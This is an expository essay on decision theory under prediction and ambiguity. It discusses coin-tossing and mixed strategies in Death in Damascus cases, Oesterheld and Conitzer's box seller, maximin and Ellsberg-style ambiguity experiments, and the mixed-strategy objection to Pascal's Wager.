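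Schwarz suggests that CDT might give no advice here, or might need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. If we rank each decision by its value on the supposition that it has been made, as EDT does, the toss comes out best. Weirich's rule for unstable cases eliminates none of the three options and then also selects the toss, at 4.9. It still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because no chain of comparisons leads from two-boxing back to one-boxing. Ahmed's case is therefore a problem for some versions of CDT, but a causal theorist can accept a version that recommends buying the coin.

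Schwarz also doubts that buying the coin is obviously rational. If you must give up your arms for it, and that loss is smaller than 5, EDT recommends buying it. But if you are confident that you will buy it, you should think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so you could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep your arms. This explains well why the purchase is unstable, but someone who follows the reasoning to Aleppo may still find Death there.

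### Doubts about Death

Lu questions whether anyone could have the powers that Ahmed gives to Death. If Death extrapolates from your past behaviour, he has no earlier choices like this one to use. If he simulates your deliberation, the simulation stops when you are evenly balanced between the options, and after that your choice seems random even to you.

But a choice can seem random to you without being random. Soares and Levinstein call such a tie-break pseudo-random, because you can find no pattern in it but Death knows how it will turn out. If you always settle ties in alphabetical order, for example, a good enough simulation of you will also go to Aleppo. Lu's objection shows that Ahmed's story needs an explanation of this kind, and pseudo-random tie-breaking can supply one.

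Lu also compares two penalty kicks, each against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of shots. You have a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar on your hand. The first goalkeeper watches your movements up to the kick, and the gadget makes what he sees useless. The second picks a side as you step onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks you should use the gadget only against the first goalkeeper, and that people want to buy Ahmed's coin because they wrongly think of Death as still watching them, like the first goalkeeper.

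The comparison clarifies the disagreement more than it settles it. If the second goalkeeper cannot foresee what the gadget will do, players who use it score about half the time, and the others score once in a hundred attempts. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem will want the gadget in both cases. Lu accepts that followers of CDT would do badly in Ahmed's case if that case were possible and they had no free way to randomize. He blames the situation rather than the theory, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem.

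### Two boxes for sale

The situation is harder to blame if the agent could have walked away. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both buyer and seller think her prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right. A similar problem came up above in connection with correlated devices, but there the predictor simulated the agent.

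Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller was wrong. On average he therefore gets

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

and loses 25 cents. EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

For CDT, the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1 or B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. B1 is full if she predicted B2 or neither, and B2 is full if she predicted B1 or neither, so

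P(B1 full) + P(B2 full) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

This is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes is full with probability 1/2 or more. CDT values that box at

0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

or higher, and recommends a purchase. The buyer expects a gain of at least 50 cents until he has chosen, and a loss of 25 cents afterwards.

Suppose the buyer instead chooses a box by tossing a fair coin that the seller cannot predict. If she expected him to buy one of the boxes, the other is full, and the coin picks the full one half the time. He then gains 50 cents on average, and the seller loses money on the scheme.

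The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75 per cent of the time, as long as she is right more than half the time. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and puts $X in the boxes instead of $3. CDT recommends buying if X/2 is more than 1, and the buyer loses on average if (1/2 − ε)X is less than 1. Any X between 2 and 2/(1 − 2ε) satisfies both conditions. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, for example, a prize of $2.10 works. The buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses about 5.5 cents on average.

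People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online Rock–Paper–Scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. They add that a seller who knew a deterministic program's source code could predict its choice perfectly.

### Why CDT does not require the coin

Ordinary CDT does not support a causal theorist who replies that a rational buyer would toss a coin. The expected value of the toss is an average of the expected values of the two purchases, so it cannot exceed that of the better purchase. If a buyer thinks each box is equally likely to be full, CDT permits him to toss, but it also permits him to settle ties alphabetically and buy B1 every time, and a seller who knows he does this will profit.

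The boxes need not be equally good. Suppose B1 always contains an extra cent. If the probabilities are even and p₀ = 0, B1 is worth 51 cents, B2 50 cents and the toss 50.5 cents, so CDT forbids the toss.

A theory that permits only ratifiable options does require the coin. Without it, the buyer has no ratifiable option. If he supposes he will buy one box, he prefers the other, and if he supposes he will buy neither, he expects both to be full and would rather buy one. With the coin, choosing each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, but they want a theory that also works for agents who expect others to predict them to some extent.

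### Penalties for randomizing

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the seller leave both boxes empty if she foresees that a buyer will toss a coin, much as Nozick's predictor does. Even if she cannot foresee how the coin will land, the decision to toss it should be as predictable as any other. No option is then ratifiable, not even tossing the coin, because a buyer who supposes that he will toss it expects empty boxes and prefers to keep his dollar.

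This penalty can deter a buyer who follows ordinary CDT. If he suspects the seller took him for a randomizer, he will think both boxes are probably empty and decline. The seller could respond by raising the prize. If the buyer gives probability e to both boxes being empty, he will still think one box is worth buying as long as the prize is more than 2/(1 − e) dollars. But to make money at that prize, the seller has to be right more than (1 + e)/2 of the time. If e is 1/2, for example, she needs a prize above $4 and accuracy above 75 per cent.

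A simpler method is to watch the buyer and remove the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so its value under CDT is about −$1. The buyer goes back to choosing a box outright and loses 25 cents on average, as before.

If mixtures are options, tossing a coin is part of what the agent does, so the problem can penalize it. One objection is that such penalties prove nothing, since a philosopher can always invent a problem that punishes a given theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that any theory earns less than some rival if someone pays people for following the rival. But such a payment cannot make an agent give up money that it could have kept. Their buyer can keep his money by declining, and he knows the rules before he chooses.

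The penalty for a predicted toss still has an odd feature. Someone who is certain to buy B1 faces the usual seller, while someone who buys it with probability 0.9999 and otherwise buys B2 finds nothing in either box. Suppose instead that the seller detects coins by simulating the buyer twice, with independent tosses. If the simulations disagree, she leaves both boxes empty. If they agree, she fills whatever they did not buy. The buyer now has a ratifiable mixture, which is to decline with probability 0.527 and buy each box with probability about 0.237. Each box is then full with probability

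0.237² + 0.527² ≈ 1/3

so a purchase is worth exactly what it costs, and he breaks even on average.

A fixed-point argument like Nash's shows that a ratifiable mixture exists whenever the expected value of each action changes continuously with the probabilities the agent adopts. The seller can therefore leave a buyer who believes in ratifiability with no acceptable option only by reacting sharply to a tiny change in the buyer's probabilities. That makes the predicted penalty a somewhat artificial test of the buyer's theory. A defender of ordinary CDT has less reason to object to the seller who watches, because that seller only needs to see whether the buyer takes out a coin.

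### Excusing agents who have no coin

A more general defence would set aside cases in which the agent has no coin. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states this defence as the Mixed Acts Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot use mixed strategies is no reason to reject a theory.

The principle can defend a theory of ratifiable choice in the original box problem, because a coin would turn the buyer's loss into a gain. It does not defend ordinary CDT, which permits a buyer who has a coin not to use it. Nor does it apply to Dicing with Death, where the coin is available and CDT recommends against paying for it.

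Meacham rejects the principle because he thinks that adding mixed strategies changes the decision problem. In Death in Damascus, for example, a coin that Death cannot foresee turns near-certain death into an even chance of survival. If a theory gives a bad verdict when the agent has no coin, a good verdict when the agent has one does not correct it. Meacham says that a coin would be useful, but so would omniscience, and we do not excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who are not omniscient.

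He also considers two stronger claims, that agents like us can always randomize and that decision theory applies only to agents who can. He finds the first implausible because we generally lack the necessary devices. Ordinary coins are easy to find, so this objection is more convincing if the device must produce outcomes that an excellent predictor could not foresee. The second claim would leave us without advice when we need it.

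Meacham compares the principle to one about binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne relied on this ability in 2004 to defend standard decision theory. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece's value is proportional to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 for her. No single piece makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so under both CDT and EDT, she should accept each one, and she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop.

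The three authors conclude that Eve's disaster does not count against standard decision theory, because rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle. He replies, as he did about coins, that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem.

The Binding Principle also affects the dispute between CDT and EDT. Arntzenius described ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whether she predicts a win or a loss, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better to a follower of EDT, who bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 overall. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction,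 bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

This gives causal theorists an answer when evidential theorists point to their winnings in Newcomb's problem. But an EDT agent who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcement, so under the Binding Principle her loss does not count against EDT. The principle does not excuse a CDT agent who faces a prediction made before he was born, since binding himself now cannot change it. A causal theorist who accepts the principle therefore can no longer use this answer. The Mixed Acts Principle helps both sides, EDT in the two-door game and theories of ratifiable choice in the box problem.

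The Binding Principle and the Mixed Acts Principle both need a qualification. Meacham credits Elga with the point that a rule might tell people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they cannot. Nobody would excuse the rule's bad advice to the second group. Meacham suggests limiting the Binding Principle to rules that depend only on the agent's beliefs, utilities and available options. The Mixed Acts Principle would need some other restriction, because a rule that meets this one could still recommend minimizing expected utility whenever the options include no mixtures.

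### When the excuse works

Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a decision rule is not at fault for needing mixtures to avoid a bad result if no rule could avoid that result without them. We can use this principle to test the cases we have discussed.

In the two-door game, exact copies without coins cannot get more than 30 under any rule, so the lack of a coin is a good defence of EDT's result. In the box problem, a buyer without a coin can avoid the loss by declining, as EDT recommends, and on Olympus, a traveller without a coin can get 500 by making the climb. The lack of a coin therefore does not excuse CDT's results in these two cases. In Death in Damascus, no theory can save the man without a coin, so his death is no objection to CDT, but EDT at least gives him a stable recommendation.

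The same test applies to binding. Meacham describes a rule under which agents do whatever they would originally have wanted to bind themselves to do. The rule permits Eve to stop after a finite number of pieces even though she cannot bind herself. In the box problem, binding and coins help with different losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step in which the buyer can pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. A follower of CDT pays, because he expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents. If he could bind himself on Monday to buy nothing, he would save the 20 cents. But if his first decision comes on Tuesday, binding does not help him, because CDT then recommends buying a box.

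The best defence of CDT is that people who avoid the loss have not made a better choice. When the buyer chooses, he believes he can pay $1 for a box worth at least $1.50. The seller has ensured that this belief will look wrong whichever box the buyer takes, but the buyer may still be right to act on it. On this view, a buyer without a coin loses money because of bad luck, not because CDT is mistaken.

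Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, supports part of this defence. He argues that higher average returns in one problem show little, because for almost any two theories there is a case that favours either one. His own example favours a version of CDT due to Gallow. Chooser sees a fair coin land and says "Up" or "Down". Demon hears this and tries to guess how the coin landed, having already predicted Chooser's plan for each result. Chooser's payoffs are:

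| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down" and gets 44, because Demon has foreseen this and guesses tails. If Chooser says "Up" after both results, Demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so "Up" is worth only 34 after tails. But EDT's plan also lets Demon guess correctly after heads, so it averages 42 overall. Gallow's theory recommends always saying "Up", which averages 127.

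Weatherson gives Chooser only four pure plans, and only Demon randomizes. He makes no general assumption in the argument about whether ideal agents can randomize. Letting Chooser randomize would not change the recommendation in this game, at least for EDT. If Chooser said "Down" after tails with some probability p above zero and Demon foresaw p, Demon would guess heads on hearing "Up" and tails on hearing "Down". After tails, the mixture would be worth 40 + 4p, which is highest when p = 1, so EDT would still recommend always saying "Down" after tails.

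An agent can reason ideally without having a coin or any use for one. According to *Why Be Random?*, a randomizing device provably helps agents with finite memory, even if they are otherwise ideal. An agent with unlimited memory would need some other reason to carry a coin, such as facing a predictor.

Weatherson's argument makes it harder to conclude that EDT is better than CDT just because, in the box problem, EDT's followers keep their dollar. It does less to make the purchase look sensible. Unlike a two-boxer, who leaves with at least $1,000, the buyer knows he will regret the purchase as soon as he has paid.

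## Rules that judge options by their worst case

CDT and EDT both need probabilities for the states of the world, but an agent may have only a rough idea of these, or none at all. Several rules for such agents rank options by how badly they could turn out. These rules can favour a coin toss even when nobody predicts or copies the agent, because the toss can replace a good payoff in one state and a bad payoff in another with a moderate expected payoff in both.

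### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, recommends the option with the highest worst payoff. Minimax regret works with differences instead. The regret of an option in a state is the gap between its payoff there and the best payoff available in that state, and the rule recommends the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Consider three pure actions, a, b and c:

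| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rules recommend c if only pure actions are available, and the fair coin if mixtures are available too. No other mixture does as well. If a mixture selects c with probability γ, its payoffs in the two states average 0.5 − 0.1γ, and its worst payoff cannot exceed that average. The worst payoff therefore reaches 0.5 only if γ is zero and a and b are equally likely.

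In each state, the expected payoff of tossing the coin is the average of the payoffs of a and b, as linearity requires. But its lowest expected payoff across the states is higher than the average of their worst payoffs, because a does badly in state 2 and b does badly in state 1. If c paid more than 0.5, it would be the best option under both rules, with or without mixtures.

Maximin and minimax regret can also recommend differently weighted coins. In the traveller's problem, the short trip is worth 10 without a delay and 0 with one, and the long trip is worth 5 without a delay and 9 with one. If she has no coin, both rules recommend the long trip. If she can use a coin of any bias, maximin recommends taking the short trip with probability 2/7, which makes her expected utility 6.43 whether or not there is a delay. Minimax regret recommends a probability of 5/14, which makes her expected regret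 3.21 in both states.

### Regret and new options

An option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add a pure action d that pays 2 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. The best payoff in state 1 is now 2, so the greatest regrets are 1 for a, 2 for b, 1.6 for c and 2 for d. Minimax regret now selects a instead of c. This violates contraction consistency, since a was also on the shorter list but was not selected from it. Maximin still selects c, because the payoffs of the other options have not changed.

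Adding mixtures cannot have this effect. In any state, a mixture's payoff is an average of its components' payoffs, so adding it never raises the best available payoff, and the regrets of the pure actions stay the same. Therefore, if minimax regret permits a pure action in the mixed extension, it also permits that action in the original problem. The switch from c to the fair coin is like EDT's switch in the two-door game, because in both cases the longer list contains a better option.

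### Sets of probabilities

Maximin ignores whatever the agent does know about the probabilities. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that takes account of it, called maximin expected utility. The agent has a set C of probability distributions that she considers possible, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility:

V(m) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(m, s)

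Battigalli and colleagues point out that this rule becomes maximin if C contains every distribution and ordinary expected utility if C contains only one.

Suppose the agent thinks the probability of state 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. Then a and b are each worth at least 0.3, c is worth 0.4, and a fair coin toss between a and b is worth 0.5 whatever the probability. She chooses c if only pure actions are available, and the coin toss if mixed strategies are allowed too. The coin helps her only because she is unsure whether a or b is better. If her range were 0.6 to 0.8, a would be worth at least 0.6 and she would choose it over the coin toss.

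Zollman applies the rule to a traveller who knows that her route is delayed 20 per cent of the time, but up to 70 per cent of the time in weather like tomorrow's. With our utilities, the short trip is worth at least 3 and the long trip at least 5.8. Using the coin that selects the short trip with probability 2/7 is again worth 6.43.

The uncertainty can also concern values. Zollman describes another traveller, who must choose between a trip that is better for his career and one that is better for his family, and does not know how to weigh career against family. Suppose each trip scores 1 on one value and 0 on the other. If he considers every weighting reasonable and judges each option by its lowest weighted score, each trip gets 0 and choosing by a fair coin toss gets 0.5.

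### Theorems about mixed extensions

Battigalli and colleagues prove which conditions on an agent's preferences over mixtures lead to which rule. They begin by assuming that the agent ranks all mixtures in a consistent order, maximizes expected utility when she knows all the chances, and never ranks an option below another that it equals or beats in every state. They show that such an agent is indifferent between any two mixtures that give the same chances of each consequence in every state. Her choices from different lists also satisfy contraction consistency. Minimax regret violates that condition, as the example with d shows, so their theorems do not cover it.

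They then add a continuity condition, which rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change. Given these assumptions, the agent maximizes expected utility if and only if she satisfies independence. Independence means that if she is indifferent between two options, she remains indifferent when each is mixed half-and-half with the same third option.

Maximin violates independence in our example. It ranks a and b equally, since the worst payoff of each is 0. Mixing each half and half with b turns a into the fair coin, whose worst payoff is 0.5, but leaves b unchanged, so maximin now prefers the coin. Replacing independence with "extreme caution" leads to maximin. An extremely cautious agent strictly prefers a lottery with known chances to any option that is worse than it in even one state.

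A milder condition, due to Schmeidler, is uncertainty aversion. If an agent is indifferent between two options, she must consider a half-and-half mixture of them at least as good as either. Expected utility and the worst-case rules both satisfy this condition, since the mixture is always exactly as good under expected utility, and never worse and sometimes better under the worst-case rules. Battigalli and colleagues show that, as long as the agent can conceive of every possible bet, if her preferences satisfy this condition and the basic ones, she acts as if she scored each option under every probability distribution and judged it by its lowest score. The score rises with expected utility, but it can also depend on how plausible the distribution is.

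### The order of the toss and the state

We calculated the coin's value of 0.5 by taking each state in turn and averaging over the two results of the toss. We could instead take each result in turn and look for the worst state. After heads the agent has a, with a worst payoff of 0. After tails she has b, with a worst payoff of 0. By this method the coin is worth 0:

Lowest average: min(½ × 1 + ½ × 0, ½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0.5

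Average of the lowest: ½ × min(1, 0) + ½ × min(0, 1) = 0

The order doesn't matter for someone who maximizes expected utility, because both steps are averages. A worst-case rule combines an average with a minimum, and changing their order can change the result. An agent who always applied maximin after the toss would value a mixture at the weighted average of its components' worst payoffs. Her rule would be linear in mixing, so she would choose c whether or not mixtures were available.

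The framework of Battigalli and colleagues cannot represent this difference. In their model, the agent commits to a mixture and gets the same chances in each state, whether the toss comes before or after the state is settled. They quote the assumption of the statistician Frank Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann that it is "immaterial whether the wheel is spun before or after the race". This is reasonable if the agent cannot change her mind between the two events.

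### Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg

The order of evaluation is central to a dispute that began when Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow the standard postulates of expected utility theory. In his best-known example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known ratio. No single probability fits these preferences, because someone who prefers the known urn for bets on either colour must think that red and black each have a probability below one half in the other urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

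Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion, and maximin expected utility allows it. If the probability of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour there is worth 0.3, while a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5.

Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that tossing a coin makes the unknown urn just as good as the known one. If you bet on red when a fair coin lands heads and on black when it lands tails, you have an even chance of winning whatever ball comes out, which is the same chance the known urn offers. Raiffa concluded that there is no reason to strictly prefer the known urn.

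Battigalli and colleagues accept that the coin and the known urn are equivalent, but not that this undermines Ellsberg's example. An agent can be indifferent between the two while preferring both to a bet on a particular colour in the unknown urn. On this view, Raiffa showed that a coin is valuable to someone averse to ambiguity, but not that the aversion is a mistake.

*Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito 2014) raises three further problems for Raiffa's argument. The argument assumes that you evaluate the toss separately for each colour of ball. If you evaluate it separately for each side of the coin, you face an ambiguous bet whichever side comes up. It also assumes that you can stick to the result, which may be hard if you slightly prefer red and the coin selects black. Finally, Ellsberg noted in his original paper that nobody in his example can choose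 both an urn and a colour. Someone who can only choose between red in one urn and red in the other cannot mix red with black, so Raiffa added an option to the problem.

### When a coin removes only part of the ambiguity

Saito's own model allows for both ways of evaluating a toss. It includes a number δ between 0 and 1 for how far the agent believes that randomizing removes the effects of ambiguity. If V is maximin expected utility, a mixture m is worth

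W(m) = δ · V(m) + (1 − δ) · Σᵢ mᵢ · V(aᵢ)

An agent with δ = 1 agrees with Raiffa, and one with δ = 0 gets no benefit from a coin. In our example with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, the fair coin is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ), which is more than the 0.4 from c only if δ is above 0.5.

Under the model, experimental results also depend on who picks the colour. If the experimenter names it, the agent will give up as much as 0.2 in utility to bet on the known urn. If she can pick it herself, she can randomize in her head and will give up only 0.2(1 − δ). She therefore seems less averse to ambiguity when she has more options, although her attitude is the same.

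*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) relates the effect of a coin to when the unknown probabilities are settled. In its model, the agent believes that nature has already selected one of several sets of probabilities and will select a distribution from that set after she moves. A coin protects her only against the earlier selection. Suppose the selected set gives state 1 a probability either between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.7. In the first case, a is worth at least 0.3 and b at least 0.6, and in the second these values are reversed. The fair coin is therefore worth 0.45 in both cases. This is more than the 0.3 she can count on from a or b alone, but less than the 0.5 she would get if the toss removed all the ambiguity.

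An agent is dynamically consistent if her preferences beforehand agree with those she will have as she learns more. Saito cites a result by Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey that such an agent has no preference for randomizing. The example of a, b and c suggests why. If she will value both a and b at 0 once the coin has landed, she cannot consistently value the toss at 0.5 beforehand.

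### Experiments on Raiffa's coin

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people find Raiffa's argument convincing. Students in California could win $10 by betting on the colour of a ball. One box held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. The students could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also let a fair coin choose between green and yellow. Using the coin wins half the time whatever the ratio, so it is better than betting on white, which wins 49 per cent of the time.

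Before choosing, some students watched short videos that matched the two orders of evaluation. One explained that the coin gives an even chance of winning for each possible colour of ball. The other explained that, for each side of the coin, the chance of winning is unknown. Students without the coin option heard the same arguments about an imaginary coin.

| | White, no coin option | White, coin option | Coin, coin option |
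|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Video for the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

After both videos, 23 per cent of students bet on white if the coin was on their list, compared with 58 per cent if it was not. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent without the coin option was not statistically significant. Each group had between 44 and 60 students.

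The results fit the idea that many people are averse to ambiguity and value a coin that someone else will toss and act on for them. An imaginary coin seems to be a poor substitute, since most students who were not offered the coin still bet on white after both videos. But no standard model of ambiguity aversion can explain the 23 per cent who bet on white when the coin was available. In earlier experiments that Kuzmics and colleagues review, few people chose the coin at all, and most did not care whether the toss came before or after the draw, which is evidence that the order of events does not explain their choices.

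Kuzmics had earlier proved more generally that someone who can randomize and stick to the result never makes choices that fit these models but conflict with expected utility. For example, nobody who maximizes expected utility would choose c, because at least one of a and b has an expected utility of at least 0.5 whatever the probability of state 1. But someone who thinks the two states are equally likely could choose the fair coin, which is then as good as a or b. Adding mixtures therefore makes the cautious agent's choice consistent with maximizing expected utility.

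This creates a difficulty for experimenters, who often ask several questions and pay for one selected at random. A person who bets on red in one question and black in another then has something like Raiffa's coin, even if she never randomizes herself. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon 2022) reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants in one experiment treated their choices as a single problem, while the other half treated each question separately.

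### After the coin has landed

Zollman's main objection to worst-case rules is that they can make an agent want to toss again, as in the Platonia dilemma. The agent with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 values the toss at 0.5, but once it has selected a or b, she values that option at only 0.3. She would then rather toss again, or switch to c, which she values at 0.4. If she can always toss again, she may never act on a result, or may give up and take c.

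She also has a reason to avoid information. If a friend tosses the coin and acts on the result without telling her, she keeps a prospect worth 0.5. If she expects to hear the result and switch to c, her prospect is worth only 0.4, so she would give up almost 0.1 in utility to avoid hearing it. In standard decision theory, an agent never gives up utility to avoid free information.

The same problem can affect people who enjoy risk. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, agents may give more or less weight to the chance of a good outcome than its probability warrants. Zollman describes a risk-seeking agent of this kind whose best option is to choose between two gambles by tossing a nearly fair coin. By his formula, the gambles are worth about 1.38 and 1.79 separately, and the mixture is worth about 2.42. If the coin selects the first gamble, she will wish she had chosen the second.

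One reply is that the agent can commit herself to the plan. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, a student who chose the coin could not change the bet after the toss. Commitment keeps the agent to her plan, but it does not explain why a rational agent should need protection from her own later judgement. A defender of maximin expected utility could answer that the plan was for the whole gamble, and that one unwelcome result is no reason to reconsider it. The agent must then keep judging the plan as it looked before the toss, even though the rule ranks her options differently given what she now knows.

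Another reply is to toss the coin after the state is settled. Kuzmics and colleagues had a student draw the balls and show them to everyone before tossing the coin, so nobody ever knew how the coin had landed without also knowing the colour of the ball. The students could still be disappointed, but only as anyone might be after losing an ordinary lottery. The traveller can't toss the coin that late, because she has to book a trip before she knows whether there will be a delay.

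One can also give up maximin expected utility. Zollman notes that several supporters of imprecise probabilities have done so for broadly these reasons. An agent who keeps the rule but applies it only after the toss also avoids the objection, since she never strictly prefers a mixture to all of its components. In our example she chooses c, which guarantees her 0.4, although a coin toss would have given her an expected 0.5 in either state.

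## Pascal's Wager and infinite utilities

A mixture can change an argument's conclusion even if it is no better than the best pure action. If one outcome has infinite utility, mixtures that seem clearly worse than the best action can have the same expected utility. The standard example is an argument for religious belief by the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal.

Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should "wager" for God. To wager for God is to take up a way of life that fosters belief and keep to it until death. Anyone who does not do this wagers against God, so nobody can avoid the choice. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs the argument from three premises:

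1. The utilities are those in the table below, where a, b and c are finite.
2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a positive probability, p.
3. Rationality requires you to maximize expected utility.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a | ∞ |
| Wager against God | b | c | finite |

Multiplying ∞ by any positive number gives ∞, and so does adding a finite number to it. Wagering for God is therefore worth p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞, while wagering against is worth a finite amount, F = pb + (1 − p)c. This holds for any p above zero, so the argument applies equally to someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion and someone who thinks it is one half. If these two pure actions are the only options, wagering for God is the better one.

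### The coin and the lottery

Many critics reject one of the premises, for example by denying that anything could have infinite utility. The mixed-strategy objection, which Antony Duff published in 1986 and Hájek developed, grants all three. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The toss is worth

½ × ∞ + ½ × F = ∞

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, do the same calculation for a lottery with a million tickets, where you wager for God only if ticket number 1 wins:

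1/1,000,000 × ∞ + 999,999/1,000,000 × F = ∞

If p is 1/100, wagering outright gives you a 1 in 100 chance of salvation, the coin 1 in 200 and the lottery 1 in 100 million. All three have the same expected utility, so the premises do not require you to wager outright.

The objection applies even without a coin, because whatever you do today, there is some chance that you will wager for God later in life. Hájek gives the example of someone who goes for a beer to avoid thinking about the Wager. If there is a positive chance that this person will wager anyway, going for the beer also has infinite expected utility. Every action then has the same expected utility, and practical reasoning becomes useless. Hájek takes this to refute the use of such infinite utilities in decision theory.

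### A tie instead of an improvement

Linearity holds here, unlike in the two-door game, because the coin is worth the weighted average of ∞ and F. No mixture is better than wagering outright. But because one of the utilities is infinite, a mixture can tie with wagering even if it will almost certainly select the inferior action. With finite utilities, a mixture ties with the best action only if every action it might select is among the best.

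With or without mixtures, wagering for God outright is permissible and wagering against God outright is not, so contraction consistency is satisfied. Adding mixtures only means that wagering for God is no longer the sole permissible option. This is enough to undermine Pascal's argument, which concludes that wagering is required. The critic needs to assume only that the agent could have tossed a coin.

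One might reply that tossing a coin adds a row to the decision table, so the objection is to the first premise rather than to the argument's validity. Hájek answers that decision theorists usually list only the pure actions and assume that mixtures of them are also available. He adds that the distinction matters little, because the argument is unsound whether it is invalid or has a false premise. The argument would succeed for someone who accepted the premises and had only two options, each certain to be carried out.

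Several replies make outright wagering the only best option again, but each adds something to Pascal's premises or replaces one of them.

### Ranking options by the chance of salvation

George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when several options have infinite expected utility, we should choose the one with the highest probability of the infinite reward. This rules out the coin and the lottery. Hájek and Jackson report a supporting example by Jackson and Rogers (2019), who compare a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward with a 0.1 chance of the same reward. The first is clearly better, although both have infinite expected utility by Pascal's calculation.

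The rule is plausible and makes the argument valid, but Hájek points out that it adds a premise Pascal never states. It also looks ad hoc if its only purpose is to break this tie.

### Replacing the infinite utility

Another approach is to change how we represent infinite value, so that a 50% chance of salvation is worth less than certain salvation. One way to do this is with the surreal numbers, which John Conway constructed in the 1970s. They include the real numbers, infinite numbers such as ω, and infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The usual rules of arithmetic apply to all of them, so ω/2 is less than ω, and ω + 1 is greater.

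If salvation is worth the infinite surreal number ω, wagering outright is worth pω + (1 − p)a, where p is the probability that God exists and a is the payoff of wagering if God does not. Flipping a coin to decide whether to wager is worth about half as much. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) give this approach a foundation by proving that a surreal utility function can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of lotteries if those preferences satisfy versions of four standard axioms. They conclude that wagering outright is better than every mixed strategy.

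This approach requires a stronger second premise. If p is 1/ω, wagering for God is worth about 1 + a and wagering against is worth about c, so someone who would give up more than 1 unit of earthly utility by wagering for God should not do so. The agent's probability must therefore be positive and not infinitesimal. Hájek thinks Pascal saw this, because Pascal assumed a finite number of chances of loss. But the stronger premise is harder to defend. Chen and Rubio argue that infinitesimal probabilities can be reasonable. Their example is a woman who would accept a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets and a $10 prize, but would not pay anything for it.

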